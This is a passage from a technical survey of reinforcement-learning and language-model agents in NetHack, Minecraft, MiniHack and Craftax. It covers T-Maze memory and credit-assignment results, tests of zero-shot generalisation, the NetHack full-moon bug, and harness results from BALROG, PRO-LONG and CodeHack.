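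The discount factor may have contributed to that failure. Ni and colleagues define the mazes without discounting, but they trained every agent with $\gamma = 0.99$. Reading the sign adds half a point at the end of the game. Discounted to the start, that is about 0.04 in a 250-step game and 0.003 in a 500-step one. The passive maze avoids this problem because the reward comes immediately after the turn. Training with a discount factor closer to 1 would show how much of the failure came from discounting.

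Exploration also mattered more than the design suggests. Training in the 500-step active maze lasted 4,000 games, and the share of random moves fell to one in 500 over roughly the first 400 games. If the agent preferred to walk straight ahead by then, it would step back to the sign by chance in only about two of the remaining 3,600 games. Reading the sign would then help only if the agent already knew how to use it at the junction.

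Neither point undermines the comparison between the networks, which had the same discounting and random moves. A much better memory was not enough to solve the active maze. But the result applies to small Transformers that learned through temporal-difference updates while playing, and other learning rules might do better.

### Later studies of memory

*AMAGO* (2023) extended the finding about memory with a Transformer agent that solved the passive maze at 10,000 steps, the limit set by GPU memory. *AMAGO* treats long delays as a separate problem and addresses them by training value estimates with many discount factors at once.

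An agent can retain information for a long time with little memory. In *Beyond Sliding Windows*, Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues (2025) let an agent choose which old observation to discard when a new one arrives. In the passive maze, it needed room for only two observations, the sign and the current view, however long the corridor was. They trained the agent in a corridor of length 16 and tested it in one of length one million.

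Transformers are also worse than LSTMs at some memory tasks. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, built an Endless T-Maze, a series of corridors in which each new sign replaces the last. A NetHack player must similarly update what they remember when a monster moves or a door opens. LSTM agents did well, while Transformer agents often failed at anything beyond remembering a single sign. In *ALER* (2026), which reports results for corridors of two to five steps, the LSTM agent succeeded in 100% of games with one, three or five corridors. A Transformer designed for reinforcement learning succeeded in 47%, 15% and 4%, close to the 50%, 12.5% and 3% expected from guessing every turn.

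These corridors are too short to exceed a Transformer's memory, so the difficulty must lie in training it to use that memory. In *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs*, Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) also found weaknesses in Transformers, both in theory and in experiments, and got better results from a simple recurrent network. Ni and colleagues' result therefore supports using Transformers to remember one early fact, but it does not show that they are better at memory in general.

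### Later studies of credit assignment

Some later results that seem to contradict the finding about credit assignment measure something else. *Memo* (2025) argues that Transformers assign credit more efficiently because attention links a late outcome directly to an early memory. Its test is a T-Maze of length 2,000 in which the agent can only move forward until the final choice. The agent has to learn which observation to store, but no early action affects the reward, so this is a test of memory by Ni and colleagues' definition.

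*CORA* (2026) describes a Transformer, trained on recorded play, that achieved state-of-the-art results on tasks including an 11-by-11 version of MiniGrid-Memory. That maze has the same structure as the active T-Maze, but its credit length is at most 33 steps by Ni and colleagues' rule, which multiplies the maze's side by three. The same researchers had already found that Transformers help over such distances.

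Changing how agents learn has helped more than changing their memory. In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021), an ordinary agent failed to learn to pick up the key in Key-to-Door. A second agent, which also learned which earlier states predicted later rewards and received extra reward for reaching them, picked up the key and opened the door while still collecting all the apples. In *Decision Transformer*, the successful agents learned from recordings of complete games whose outcomes were known, while temporal-difference learning did poorly on the same recordings.

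In *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Ma, Ni and colleagues (2024) studied agents that use a world model to calculate how changing an early action would change a later reward. In an ordinary Transformer world model, each predicted state becomes an input to the next prediction, so the calculation has to pass back through every state in between, and its result can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Ma and colleagues instead predicted each state from the starting state and the list of actions, which connects the reward directly to the action. Agents trained this way learned better policies on long tasks. However, the analysis assumes a world without chance events, and many events in NetHack are random.

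*Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) treats memory and credit assignment as a single ability to connect events that are far apart in time. Ni and colleagues agree that the two are linked, since an agent learns what to remember from later rewards and needs some record of its actions to assign credit to them. But separating them is useful in practice, because a larger memory may solve a memory problem without improving credit assignment.

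### MiniHack: adding one difficulty at a time

T-Mazes are far simpler than NetHack or Minecraft, and MiniHack falls in between. Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues (2021), in *MiniHack the Planet*, built it on NetHack's engine, so a designer can use the game's monsters, objects and rules in levels made for a single purpose. The designer also chooses which events earn a reward and which actions are available. In one level, an apple lies at the centre of a labyrinth, guarded by a minotaur that can kill the agent at once. To eat the apple, the agent has to find a wand of death, recognise the minotaur and zap the wand in its direction.

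MiniHack runs about 240 times as fast as MineRL. It came with 44 navigation tasks and another set that requires using objects. The object tasks have 75 actions, and many require several in a row. For example, to put on a ring, the agent chooses the command, then the ring, then a hand. If only one of the 75 actions is right at each step, an agent choosing at random gets all three right about once in 420,000 tries.

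Samvelyan and colleagues tested IMPALA agents, and on the navigation tasks they also tried two bonuses for exploration. The agents solved many simple tasks and failed when the designers made them harder:

- In KeyRoom, the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. Every method solved the version with the smallest room, and none solved the largest.
- In River, it has to push boulders into the water to make a bridge. No agent earned any reward once the level also had monsters and lava.
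- In MultiRoom, it has to cross a series of rooms. With two rooms, agents made no progress when the level combined monsters, locked doors and lava.

These results show where a method stops working, but not always why. A larger KeyRoom makes the key harder to find and lengthens the delay between picking it up and getting the reward. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the failure to poor generalisation, but an agent that never reaches the reward has had no chance to learn anything that could generalise.

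Another experiment gives clearer evidence that exploration is the obstacle in MultiRoom. Samvelyan and colleagues trained an agent in small rooms while a second program adjusted the rooms' contents to suit the agent's progress. The agent's performance also improved on the two-room version with every difficulty added, where it had never trained. Such an agent could therefore learn to do better at the task, and the agents that trained on it directly probably failed to learn because they succeeded too rarely.

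More recent work has used MiniHack for tests of credit assignment as well, including Henaff and colleagues' ZombieHorde and TreasureDash.

### Crafter and Craftax: small versions of the whole game

Crafter (2021) keeps much of Minecraft's structure in a two-dimensional world. The agent gathers food and materials, makes tools and avoids enemies, and every game has a new map. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Crafter's 22 achievements as a hierarchy up to eight levels deep, with collecting a diamond at the deepest level. Crafter doesn't isolate credit assignment, because an agent also has to explore and survive.

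Researchers can instead separate the causes by removing parts of the agent and keeping the game the same. *AMAGO* did this in a version of Crafter that gave the agent up to five instructions, such as making a stone pickaxe. When the agent did something else, the training program rewrote the instructions to match and stored the game as a success. With full five-step instructions, this rewriting led the agent to repeat skills it knew until it reached the limit of its abilities, where a random action might achieve something new. When the program rewrote only single goals, the agent lost the ability to complete advanced tasks. Its memory was the same, so the cause was most likely a lack of successes to learn from.

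Craftax, released in 2024, adds depth inspired by NetHack. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) compares it with Craftax-Classic, a copy of Crafter. Craftax-Classic has one floor and 17 actions, while Craftax has nine floors and 43 actions. The agent always sees its inventory in both, which removes one of the memory problems that many NetHack agents have had.

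Both versions run entirely on a graphics processor, together with the agent's training, which avoids the delay of moving data between processors. Craftax-Classic runs about 250 times as fast as the original Crafter, making experiments of more than a billion steps practical. Fast games also let researchers repeat an experiment with several random seeds, whereas Baker and colleagues could train each version of their Minecraft agent only once.

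Craftax runs fast, but agents still score poorly on it. According to *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), the best agent averaged 18% of the maximum reward. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) reports that, to its developers' knowledge, no trained agent had got beyond the first four levels. Another version of the test allows only a million steps of play, which rewards learning from little experience. On that version, *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reports a new best result of 7.09% of the maximum return. As in NetHack, one can't tell from a low score on Craftax which ability the agent lacked.

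### Why success in a small task may not carry over

A small task can show that a method works when other difficulties are removed. It can also rule out an explanation, as the passive T-Maze ruled out memory. But it can't show how often the problem it isolates stops an agent in a larger game.

Transformers can lose their memory advantage when the task is slightly richer. Ni and colleagues also tested memory in Passive Visual Match, in which the agent sees a colour, collects apples for a while and then has to choose the matching colour from three. Transformer agents had remembered a sign perfectly in the passive T-Maze, but in the longer versions of this task they chose correctly only about a third of the time, no better than guessing. They did collect more apples than the LSTM agents. Apples made up more of the total reward in longer games, so there was less to gain from learning the colour.

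The full games add many more distractions of this kind and make successes rare. In Key-to-Door, random play sometimes opens the door, so a better credit-assignment method has successes to learn from. The same method would have nothing to learn from when the goal is a diamond in Minecraft, because an untrained agent almost never finds one. A new ability may also go unused because the agent fails at something else first. The interface changes that solved three MiniHack tests brought only a modest gain in NetHack, where most agents die before many of their items could matter.

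The full games can also be easier than a small task suggests. An agent that fails in a 250-step active T-Maze may still make an iron pickaxe after thousands of steps in Minecraft, because it gets rewards along the way. In NetHack, a single command can last many turns, which shortens the chain of decisions.

Experiments within the full game avoid the problem of carrying results over, but their causes are harder to separate, as Matthews and colleagues' test of the discount factor showed. MiniHack could help to connect the two approaches, because it can reproduce parts of NetHack with the same rules. A researcher could build Medusa's Island and vary one condition at a time:

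| Version | Where the towel is | Can the agent see its inventory? | Recorded successes in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Next to the island | Yes | No |
| B | 1,000 steps earlier | Yes | No |
| C | 1,000 steps earlier | Yes | Yes |
| D | 1,000 steps earlier | No | Yes |

An agent that solved A but failed at B would have trouble with either the delay or finding enough successes. The likely cause would be a shortage of successes if it solved C, and the delay if it didn't. An agent that solved C but not D would have a memory problem. Researchers could extend the comparison to the full game by starting agents from saved positions at different distances from Medusa, much as Wołczyk and colleagues did for Sokoban.

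## Do agents generalise to worlds and tasks they have not seen?

Agents that have trained in enough different worlds do almost as well in new worlds generated by the same rules. In one NetHack experiment, about 1,000 training dungeons were enough. Agents often do worse when something other than the map changes. A Minecraft agent that could usually use a bed in an open field did much worse with a bed inside a house, and a NetHack agent reportedly lost 40% of its score because the game slightly changes its rules at full moon. In both games, language models can attempt tasks that nobody trained them to do, but they have learned from so much public text that it is hard to tell which tasks are new to them.

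### One game as a family of environments

Zero-shot generalisation is an agent's performance on new worlds or tasks without further training on them. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem as a contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a single environment, defined by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The contextual version is a family of such environments, and a context $c$ selects one. In NetHack, the context can be the seed. In a collection of Minecraft tasks, it can also include the goal.

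The state then has two parts, the situation $x$, which changes during play, and the context $c$, which stays the same until the game ends:

$$p\big((x', c') \mid (x, c), a\big) = 0 \quad \text{whenever } c' \neq c$$

The context can affect where the agent starts, what its actions do, what it sees and what earns a reward. The agent often can't observe the context directly, but it may be able to work out parts of it. For example, NetHack shuffles the colours of its potions in every game, so a player has to relearn what a ruby potion does. An agent that uses its memory to learn this during a game is still generalising zero-shot, because it has had no practice games in that dungeon.

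To test generalisation, a researcher chooses one set of contexts for training, $C_{\text{train}}$, and another for testing, $C_{\text{test}}$. If $J(\pi, C)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ over games with contexts from $C$, the generalisation gap is

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

The table gives invented scores for three NetHack agents.

| Agent | Mean score in training dungeons | Mean score in new dungeons | Gap |
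|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 5 dungeons | 3,000 | 400 | 2,600 |
| Trained on 5,000 dungeons | 900 | 850 | 50 |
| Presses keys at random | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The agent trained on five dungeons has mostly memorised them. The random agent has the smallest gap but plays worst. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues recommend performance on the test set as the main measure and the gap as a supplement. The gap can also mislead if the test worlds happen to be easier or harder than the training worlds. Detecting a small gap also requires many test games. If scores in new dungeons have a standard deviation of 800, an average over 100 games has a standard error of 80, so a gap of 50 could easily be due to chance.

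### Four kinds of novelty

A test game can be new in several ways, and an agent that copes with one may fail at another.

| What is new | Minecraft example | NetHack example |
|---|---|---|
| The map, under known rules | Looking for iron in an unfamiliar mountain range | Looking for the staircase on an unfamiliar level |
| The combination of known parts | Fighting skeletons beside lava, after meeting each separately | Playing a gnomish archaeologist, after playing human archaeologists and gnomish wizards |
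| The goal | Building a wall, after training only to mine diamonds | Looking for the Oracle, after training only on score |
| The rules | A pickaxe that takes four planks instead of three | Water that no longer rusts metal |

Kirk and colleagues use friction and gravity to illustrate testing on new combinations of familiar values. During training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. In the test, both are 0.5, so the agent has experienced each value before but never the two together.

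NetHack researchers usually draw a new seed for every training game and test the agent on seeds it has not seen. This mainly tests whether the agent can handle a new map. Kirk and colleagues argue that it checks for little beyond memorisation, because training and test games come from the same distribution, with the same rules and goal. A test game may contain a new combination by chance, but it is hard to verify that the combination never occurred in training.

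Rare situations also have little effect on the average. Suppose a situation occurs once in 10,000 games. An agent that trains for a million games meets it about 100 times, but a test of 1,000 games has a 90% chance of not including it.

Testing the other kinds of novelty requires control over what each game contains, which MiniHack gives researchers for NetHack levels. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MiniHack as a tool for studying generalisation. Tests of changed rules are less common. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues reviewed, 42 could vary the starting state but only 19 could vary the rules. A later test, in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), varies physical properties such as gravity and friction but keeps the reward the same.

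### How many dungeons are enough?

Küttler and colleagues measured the generalisation gap in NetHack by training agents on sets of one to 10,000 dungeon seeds and testing them on 100 others. One group of agents learned to find the staircase down and another to maximise score.

Agents trained on few seeds did very well in their training dungeons and poorly in new ones. Performance in new dungeons rose steadily as the number of training seeds grew, and at about 1,000 seeds it was close to performance in the training dungeons. Küttler and colleagues conclude that agents trained on that many seeds had seen too much variation to memorise it.

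Agents trained on 1,000 dungeon seeds may still have had many chances to memorise each dungeon. The main agents trained for a billion steps, or roughly a million games if a game lasts about 1,000 steps. If the agents with 1,000 seeds trained for as long, they played each dungeon about 1,000 times. Even so, learning how doors, corridors and common monsters behave was probably easier than memorising 1,000 layouts.

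The result covers only the few early levels these agents reached. An agent that survived longer would meet more kinds of monsters and items, and might need many more seeds to learn them all.

Deaths in their main experiments suggest that agents already struggled with things they had rarely seen, even though every game used a new seed. As the agents reached deeper levels, chameleons became a more common cause of death. A chameleon keeps changing into other creatures, including some that an agent has rarely seen. Küttler and colleagues compare this to a language program processing unknown words.

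### Can an agent play a different kind of hero?

Küttler and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of four NetHack roles. In the task of finding food, the monk and the tourist start with several things to eat, and an agent can earn quick rewards by eating them all at once, at the risk of choking. The valkyrie and the wizard must hunt for food. The valkyrie agent learned to keep itself fed and survived the longest, 1,713 steps on average. The same reward therefore led to different behaviour in different roles, which gives some reason to expect poor transfer between them, but the experiment did not test an agent trained on one role with another.

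In the NetHack Challenge, where agents played every role, Hambro and colleagues found that median scores were often higher for barbarians, monks, samurai and valkyries than for healers, rogues, tourists and wizards. Entrants knew about all the roles beforehand, so these differences mainly show that some roles are harder. Later results from Tuyls and colleagues and from Wołczyk and colleagues are for the human monk, so they don't show how well those agents would play a tourist.

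A direct test in NetHack would be to train one agent on twelve roles and another on all thirteen, then compare them on the role the first agent had never played. The second agent is necessary because a low score with a tourist, for example, may only reflect how weak tourists are.

### The full moon

In 2024, Bartłomiej Cupiał and Maciej Wołczyk were using reinforcement learning to improve an agent based on Jens Tuyls's model of expert NetHack play. The agent consistently scored about 5,000 points, then suddenly dropped to about 3,000, although they had not changed the code. *What kind of bug would make machine learning suddenly 40% worse* (2024) recounts the episode, based on a thread Cupiał posted on X.

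Cupiał and Wołczyk reverted to earlier code, restored all their software from a backup, tried older versions of their GPU libraries and rebuilt everything from scratch, but the score stayed at about 3,000. Finally, Cupiał asked Tuyls, who replied, correctly, that it was "probably a full moon today".

NetHack reads the date from the computer's clock. At full moon, the game displays a message that the player is lucky, adds one point to the hero's luck and makes werecreatures more likely to appear in animal form. Restoring the software from a backup didn't help because the restored version still used the computer's current date.

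Players consider the game slightly easier at full moon, so the change in difficulty doesn't explain the lower score. *What kind of bug would make machine learning suddenly 40% worse* attributes the drop to training data that did not cover full moons. The extra luck changes the odds of some events, and the greeting puts unfamiliar text on the screen at the start of the game, which could affect later decisions if the agent has memory. Nobody appears to have established which change mattered. Testing the agent with each change separately would help to find out.

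This anecdote about one agent is not a controlled experiment, but it shows a limit of testing on new seeds. All games played on the same day have the same phase of the moon, so testing the agent on 1,000 new dungeons on an ordinary day would not have revealed the weakness.

### Knowledge of actions in another part of Minecraft

Minecraft's three regions look very different. The Overworld has forests, deserts and oceans, the Nether is full of lava and red blocks, and the End has yellow blocks and black towers. Hafner and colleagues used these regions to test Dreamer 4's world model. They trained a version on video from all three regions but supplied the players' keypresses and mouse movements only for the Overworld. They then gave it actions from the Nether and the End and compared its predictions for the next 16 frames, less than a second of play, with the real video.

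The scale for scoring the predictions runs from 0%, for a model that never received any actions, to 100%, for one that received them for every region. The test model reached 76% on a measure of pixel differences and 80% on a measure that compares local patterns in the image. Much of what it had learned about actions, such as how moving the mouse turns the view, therefore also applied to scenery in which it had never seen those actions labelled.

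However, the model had already been trained on unlabelled video of the Nether and the End, so neither was entirely new to it. In an earlier experiment, a model trained only on the Overworld made poor predictions from a starting scene in the Nether. The successful test therefore combined known actions with known scenery. It also tested only whether the model could predict what a player would see, which is easier than surviving in the Nether.

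A related experiment shows that the model needed few labelled actions and learned most of what it knew about the game from video without action labels. Hafner and colleagues trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied actions for only some of them. With 10 hours of actions, it reached 53% and 75% on the two measures, and with 100 hours, it reached 85% and 100%.

### MCU: familiar tasks in new surroundings

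*MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that varies both the task and its setting. The test has 3,452 small Minecraft tasks, such as mining stone or sleeping in a bed. Each task specifies only a goal, so the location, weather and equipment can change between attempts. Researchers can also combine tasks, for example by asking the agent to mine a log and then craft sticks.

The language model GPT-4o sets up each scene and rates the agent's progress from 0 to 1 based on frames from the game. These ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, compared with 0.83 between different people's ratings.

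Zheng and colleagues tested two versions of Baker and colleagues' VPT agent. One had only learned to copy human players, while the other had also been trained with rewards for steps towards getting a diamond. The second version was much better at making a crafting table from scratch, with average progress of 0.90 compared with 0.30. But it did worse on five navigation tasks, such as finding a village, averaging 0.54 compared with 0.75.

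These figures are weak evidence of what the reward-trained agent could still do, because neither version takes instructions. An agent that has learned to pursue diamonds will keep pursuing them when the task is to find a village. The low score shows that it can't take on a new goal, but not that it has forgotten how to explore.

GROOT, another agent in the study, learns what to do from a video of the task. It performed best of the four agents tested. Zheng and colleagues compared its progress on six tasks in easy and hard settings, with ten attempts at each.

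| Task | Easy setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep in a bed | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Fight skeletons | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Build a Nether portal | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Carve a pumpkin | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Make a cake | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Mine iron ore | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The bed task gives the clearest evidence of poor generalisation. GROOT only has to recognise the bed and click on it. In the easy setting, the bed is in front of the agent on an empty plain. In the hard setting, the agent and the bed are inside a house, and GROOT sometimes clicked on a chest instead or walked out of the door. It had learned to use a bed in one kind of scene but did not reliably recognise one in another. In other tasks, the hard setting can also make the task more difficult, for example by giving the player a weaker weapon, so a lower score may have causes other than poor generalisation.

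Agents also made less progress on joined tasks than on single ones. As with Align-RUDDER's sub-tasks, every extra step is another chance to fail, so the lower progress does not necessarily mean that the agents had trouble combining skills.

### MineExplorer: tasks with unstated steps

*MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on tasks whose instructions leave out necessary steps. An instruction might ask for a certain block without mentioning that the agent must first prepare a tool to mine it.

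They started from 3,382 of MCU's tasks and used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to remove those that depend on peculiarities of Minecraft, such as its recipes, which left 1,497. They then built scenes that required one to four of these tasks and kept the 813 that passed a human check. Each attempt lasted up to three minutes of game time. The table gives the success rates of the two best models.

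| Tasks in the scene | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7% | 74.2% |
| 2 | 32.7% | 28.7% |
| 3 | 20.7% | 15.2% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 8.4% |

Again, some decline is inevitable. If Claude Opus 4.6 had completed each task in a longer scene as often as it completed single tasks, it would have succeeded in about 60% of scenes with two tasks and 36% of those with four. The actual results are close to 35%, 21% and 12% for two, three and four tasks, the rates expected if it completed each task 59% of the time. Each task was harder in a longer scene than alone, but adding a third or fourth task did not seem to make each one harder still.

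The missing instructions may not be the main reason, because a longer scene also requires more searching and walking. Isolating the effect of the instructions would require testing the same scenes with every step written out. People who examined Claude Opus 4.6's failures found that the most common problem was getting lost or failing to reach a target. Only about 10% of failures came from pursuing the wrong goal.

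The tasks were also short compared with obtaining a diamond. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a scene with more than one task, it took 107 steps on average, or about 11 seconds of game time. Ju and colleagues found that models usually finished early on tasks they could solve, and that letting an attempt run to the limit rarely led to success.

### What counts as unseen after pretraining?

If an agent has learned only by playing NetHack, researchers can list the seeds it trained on and test it on others. They can't do the same for a language model trained on much of the public internet. Without knowing the training set, they can't calculate a generalisation gap, and a task designed to be new may have already appeared in the model's training data.

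The same problem affects agents that learn from video. VPT had never played the worlds in which Baker and colleagues tested it, but the 70,000 hours of human play it learned from very likely included villages, beds and portals. MCU's tasks come partly from the Minecraft wiki and earlier benchmarks, which language models may also have been trained on.

MineExplorer's filter reduces the advantage of knowing Minecraft but can't remove that knowledge from the models. Ju and colleagues also deliberately kept tasks that depend on common sense, such as knowing that a job requires a tool. MineExplorer therefore tests whether a model can apply general knowledge in a new scene, not whether it can discover how an unfamiliar world works. Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked first, also helped build the benchmark. Ju and colleagues argue that human checks and fixed scoring rules make bias less likely.

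*Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in Minecraft reconstructions of 30 real locations, including Midtown Manhattan and Buckingham Palace. Because these places are real, the maps may be partly familiar to the models. Each of the 180 tasks requires the agent to visit between 2 and 12 places in order. GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%, while the best open-weight model completed 23.9%. The strongest models can therefore find their way through large, complicated maps under known rules.

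The models may have been helped by knowing the real places, since maps and descriptions of Manhattan are easy to find online. All the models did better outdoors than indoors. This could be because public information about interiors is often scarcer, or because buildings have more doors, stairs and floors to deal with. Testing the models on invented cities and palaces of the same size would show how much this knowledge matters.

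It is legitimate for an agent to use prior knowledge. Kirk and colleagues argue that nothing in standard reinforcement learning would lead an agent to behave correctly towards something entirely new, and that agents need knowledge from elsewhere or a way to adapt during the game. But a model that covers its eyes against Medusa because it has read about her shows a different ability from one that learned the danger by playing.

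Changing the rules could separate these abilities. In a Minecraft world with altered recipes, a model that relied on the wiki would keep trying to make tools the old way, while one that learned from the results of its actions would adjust. NetHack 5.0.0 allows a similar test. Researchers could take a model whose training data ended before the release, have it play both the old and new versions, and check whether it changes its behaviour where the rules differ.

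## How well do language-model agents play the two games?

Language-model agents now get well beyond the first levels of NetHack, but none appears to have won. The best published game reached a BALROG progression of 40.8%, within five attempts at the same seed. In Minecraft, language-model agents have beaten the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, though at least one used tools that handled most of the movement and fighting. The same model completed only about a third of the steps when it had to play from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard.

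### Agents that arrive knowing the rules

A language model has usually read NetHack guides and Minecraft recipes before its first game. To play, it needs a harness, the software that describes the game to it, stores its memory and carries out its actions. Its choice of action can be written as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, m_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation and $m_t$ is whatever the harness supplies from memory, such as recent observations or the model's own notes. Reinforcement learning changes the network's weights $\theta$. In most language-model agents the weights stay fixed, so the agent can improve between games only through a change in $m_t$ or in the code it can call.

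Language-model agents assign credit differently from agents trained with PPO. Suppose a NetHack hero dies after eating an old corpse. A PPO agent becomes slightly less likely to eat in similar situations, and needs many such deaths to learn the rule. A language model can work out the cause from a single game and write a note about it. The note helps only if the explanation is right and the harness includes it in the model's prompt when it is relevant.

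When a language model plays well, this is mainly evidence that it can plan and recall information, and only weak evidence that it could have learned the same behaviour from delayed rewards.

Long games also produce far more input than most models can take in at once. The NetHack maps from 10,000 steps come to more than 16 million characters, so every harness has to select what the model sees.

### NetHack without special tools

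In the 2024 BALROG tests, Paglieri and colleagues used a simple harness. At each step, the model received a written description, a text map and its recent history, up to 16 observations back, and then chose one action. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.5% progression.

Lack of knowledge was not the main problem. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly described the danger when asked. Paglieri and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap". An agent may, for example, fail to connect the rule with the item in front of it, or lose track of how old a corpse is.

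Newer models get much further with the same kind of harness. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best game on BALROG's public leaderboard reached 20.61%. It was one of five games that GPT-6 Astra played. The 1.5% is an average, so comparing it with this single best game exaggerates the improvement.

A harness built for NetHack can help a weaker model. Glyphbox, one such harness, gives the model commands for finding a path and exploring automatically, and lets it keep notes. GPT-5.2's best game out of 37 with Glyphbox reached 12.56%. GPT-6 Astra did better in fewer games and without those commands. Much of the recent progress has therefore come from the models rather than the harnesses.

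### PRO-LONG: a searchable record of every game

Many harnesses save memory by summarising the past, but a summary can omit a detail that becomes important later. PRO-LONG instead adds every action and the resulting observation to a text file. The model searches this file for words or analyses it with short Python programs instead of reading it all. For example, it can list the staircases it has seen or check how its health has changed.

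Fox and colleagues tested PRO-LONG with two models, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. Each agent played "lifetimes" of five games in a row, with up to 20,000 actions per game, and kept its log from one game to the next. It could submit up to 30 actions at once, but the harness stopped the sequence if the hero took damage or a new monster appeared. A second group of agents used the same models and programming tools and could write their own notes, but had no log.

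| Model | Lifetimes in each group | Average best of five games, with log | Average best of five games, without log | Best game with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 10 | 24.5% | 13.5% | 40.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 11.3% | 5.1% | 37.9% |

In the first game of a lifetime, the log made only a modest difference. The best first game, by GPT-5.6, reached 25.7%, higher than the best score on the leaderboard. Most of the log's advantage appeared in later games. Several lifetimes began with one or two games below 5% and then reached 20% to 40%.

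An agent's best game out of five tends to be better than its first, even if it learns nothing. An agent with a 10% chance of a good game has a 41% chance of at least one good game in five tries. The agents without a log also had five tries, so luck alone doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

What the agents learned is less clear, because all five games in a lifetime used the same seed and the prompt included this fact. A log of the way to the stairs lets the next hero descend faster, and depth counts towards progression. Part of the gain may therefore come from knowledge of one dungeon, like the stored routes that Go-Explore used in Montezuma's Revenge.

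It is also unclear how much of the dungeon repeats between games. NetHack builds each level when the hero first arrives there, so unless the environment uses a separate seed for building levels, earlier events can change the random numbers that determine the deeper levels. Repeating the experiment with a new seed for every game would show how much of the improvement came from general lessons, such as when to run away from a fight.

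Fox and colleagues studied how the log helps in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read files, 27.2% when it could also search them for words, and 38.3% when it could also run Python. Erasing the agent's notes after every turn made little difference as long as it had the log. Being able to search past events therefore mattered more than the agent's own summaries in these games, though this might not hold in NetHack.

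### CodeHack: single keys or ready-made skills

A language model that plays NetHack by choosing every key has to make thousands of small decisions. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* tests what happens when the model can delegate some of them to programs. The researchers wrote CodeHack, a library of Python skills, and made 78 of them available in the full game. A skill can explore the level, fight a monster, put on a helmet or go down the stairs. In hierarchical reinforcement learning terms, each skill is an option with a hand-written policy. A skill stops early if the hero loses health or a new enemy comes within reach.

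The study compares three kinds of agent: one that chooses only single commands, one that chooses only skills, and one that can use both. It tests 14 models without further training. Each model played 64 games as each kind of agent, except GPT-5, which played 32. The hero was always a human valkyrie, one of the stronger characters, and each game lasted at most 5,000 steps.

| Average over 14 models | Single commands | Both | Skills |
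|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG progression | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Score | 84 | 291 | 318 |
| Deepest level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

All 14 models got further with skills than with single commands. GPT-5 was the strongest, and its progression rose from 1.78% to 4.64%. It reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with skills and 3% without them. Skills also cut the cost of a game from $50.41 to $6.44, because one call to the model could produce many game steps.

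The models had the same knowledge in every condition, so the improvement is a poor measure of what they know. Much of the improvement came from better navigation. When the researchers removed one group of skills at a time from an agent based on Gemma-4-31B, performance fell most without the exploration and navigation skills, even when the agent could still use single commands.

A fixed set of skills can also leave an agent stuck. In one game, GPT-5 walked into a closed vault, where a guard demanded that it drop its gold, and CodeHack had no skill for that. The agent escaped because it could also issue single commands. It wasted several decisions on unrelated menus before it dropped 650 gold pieces, followed the guard's corridor out and went back to exploring with skills. Agents with both kinds of action must also decide which kind to use.

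### What a shorter sequence did for learning

CodeHack also provides one of the few direct comparisons of how language models learn NetHack from rewards. The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, with PPO, using the change in game score as the reward. All agents received the same number of updates, and nearly all results are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Actions | Depth before training | Depth after | Progression before | Progression after |
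|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Single commands | 1.08 | 1.46 | 0.12% | 1.54% |
| Llama | Both | 1.48 | 4.80 | 0.90% | 3.37% |
| Llama | Skills | 2.48 | 4.85 | 1.59% | 3.45% |
| Qwen | Single commands | 1.17 | 1.54 | 0.29% | 1.94% |
| Qwen | Both | 1.81 | 4.97 | 0.94% | 3.64% |
| Qwen | Skills | 2.45 | 5.51 | 1.49% | 4.36% |

On average, the agents with skills gained 7.2 times as much depth from training as those with single commands, but only about 1.5 times as much BALROG progression. The agents with single commands probably learned to kill monsters near the top of the dungeon, which raised their experience level, and so their progression, without taking them deeper.

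The number of decisions needed to descend a level could explain part of the difference in depth. PPO learned from stretches of 16 decisions. Suppose finding a staircase and going down takes 160 key presses or four skills. A stretch of 16 key presses covers a tenth of the search, so most stretches contain no reward for reaching a new level. A stretch of 16 skills covers four complete searches, each with its reward.

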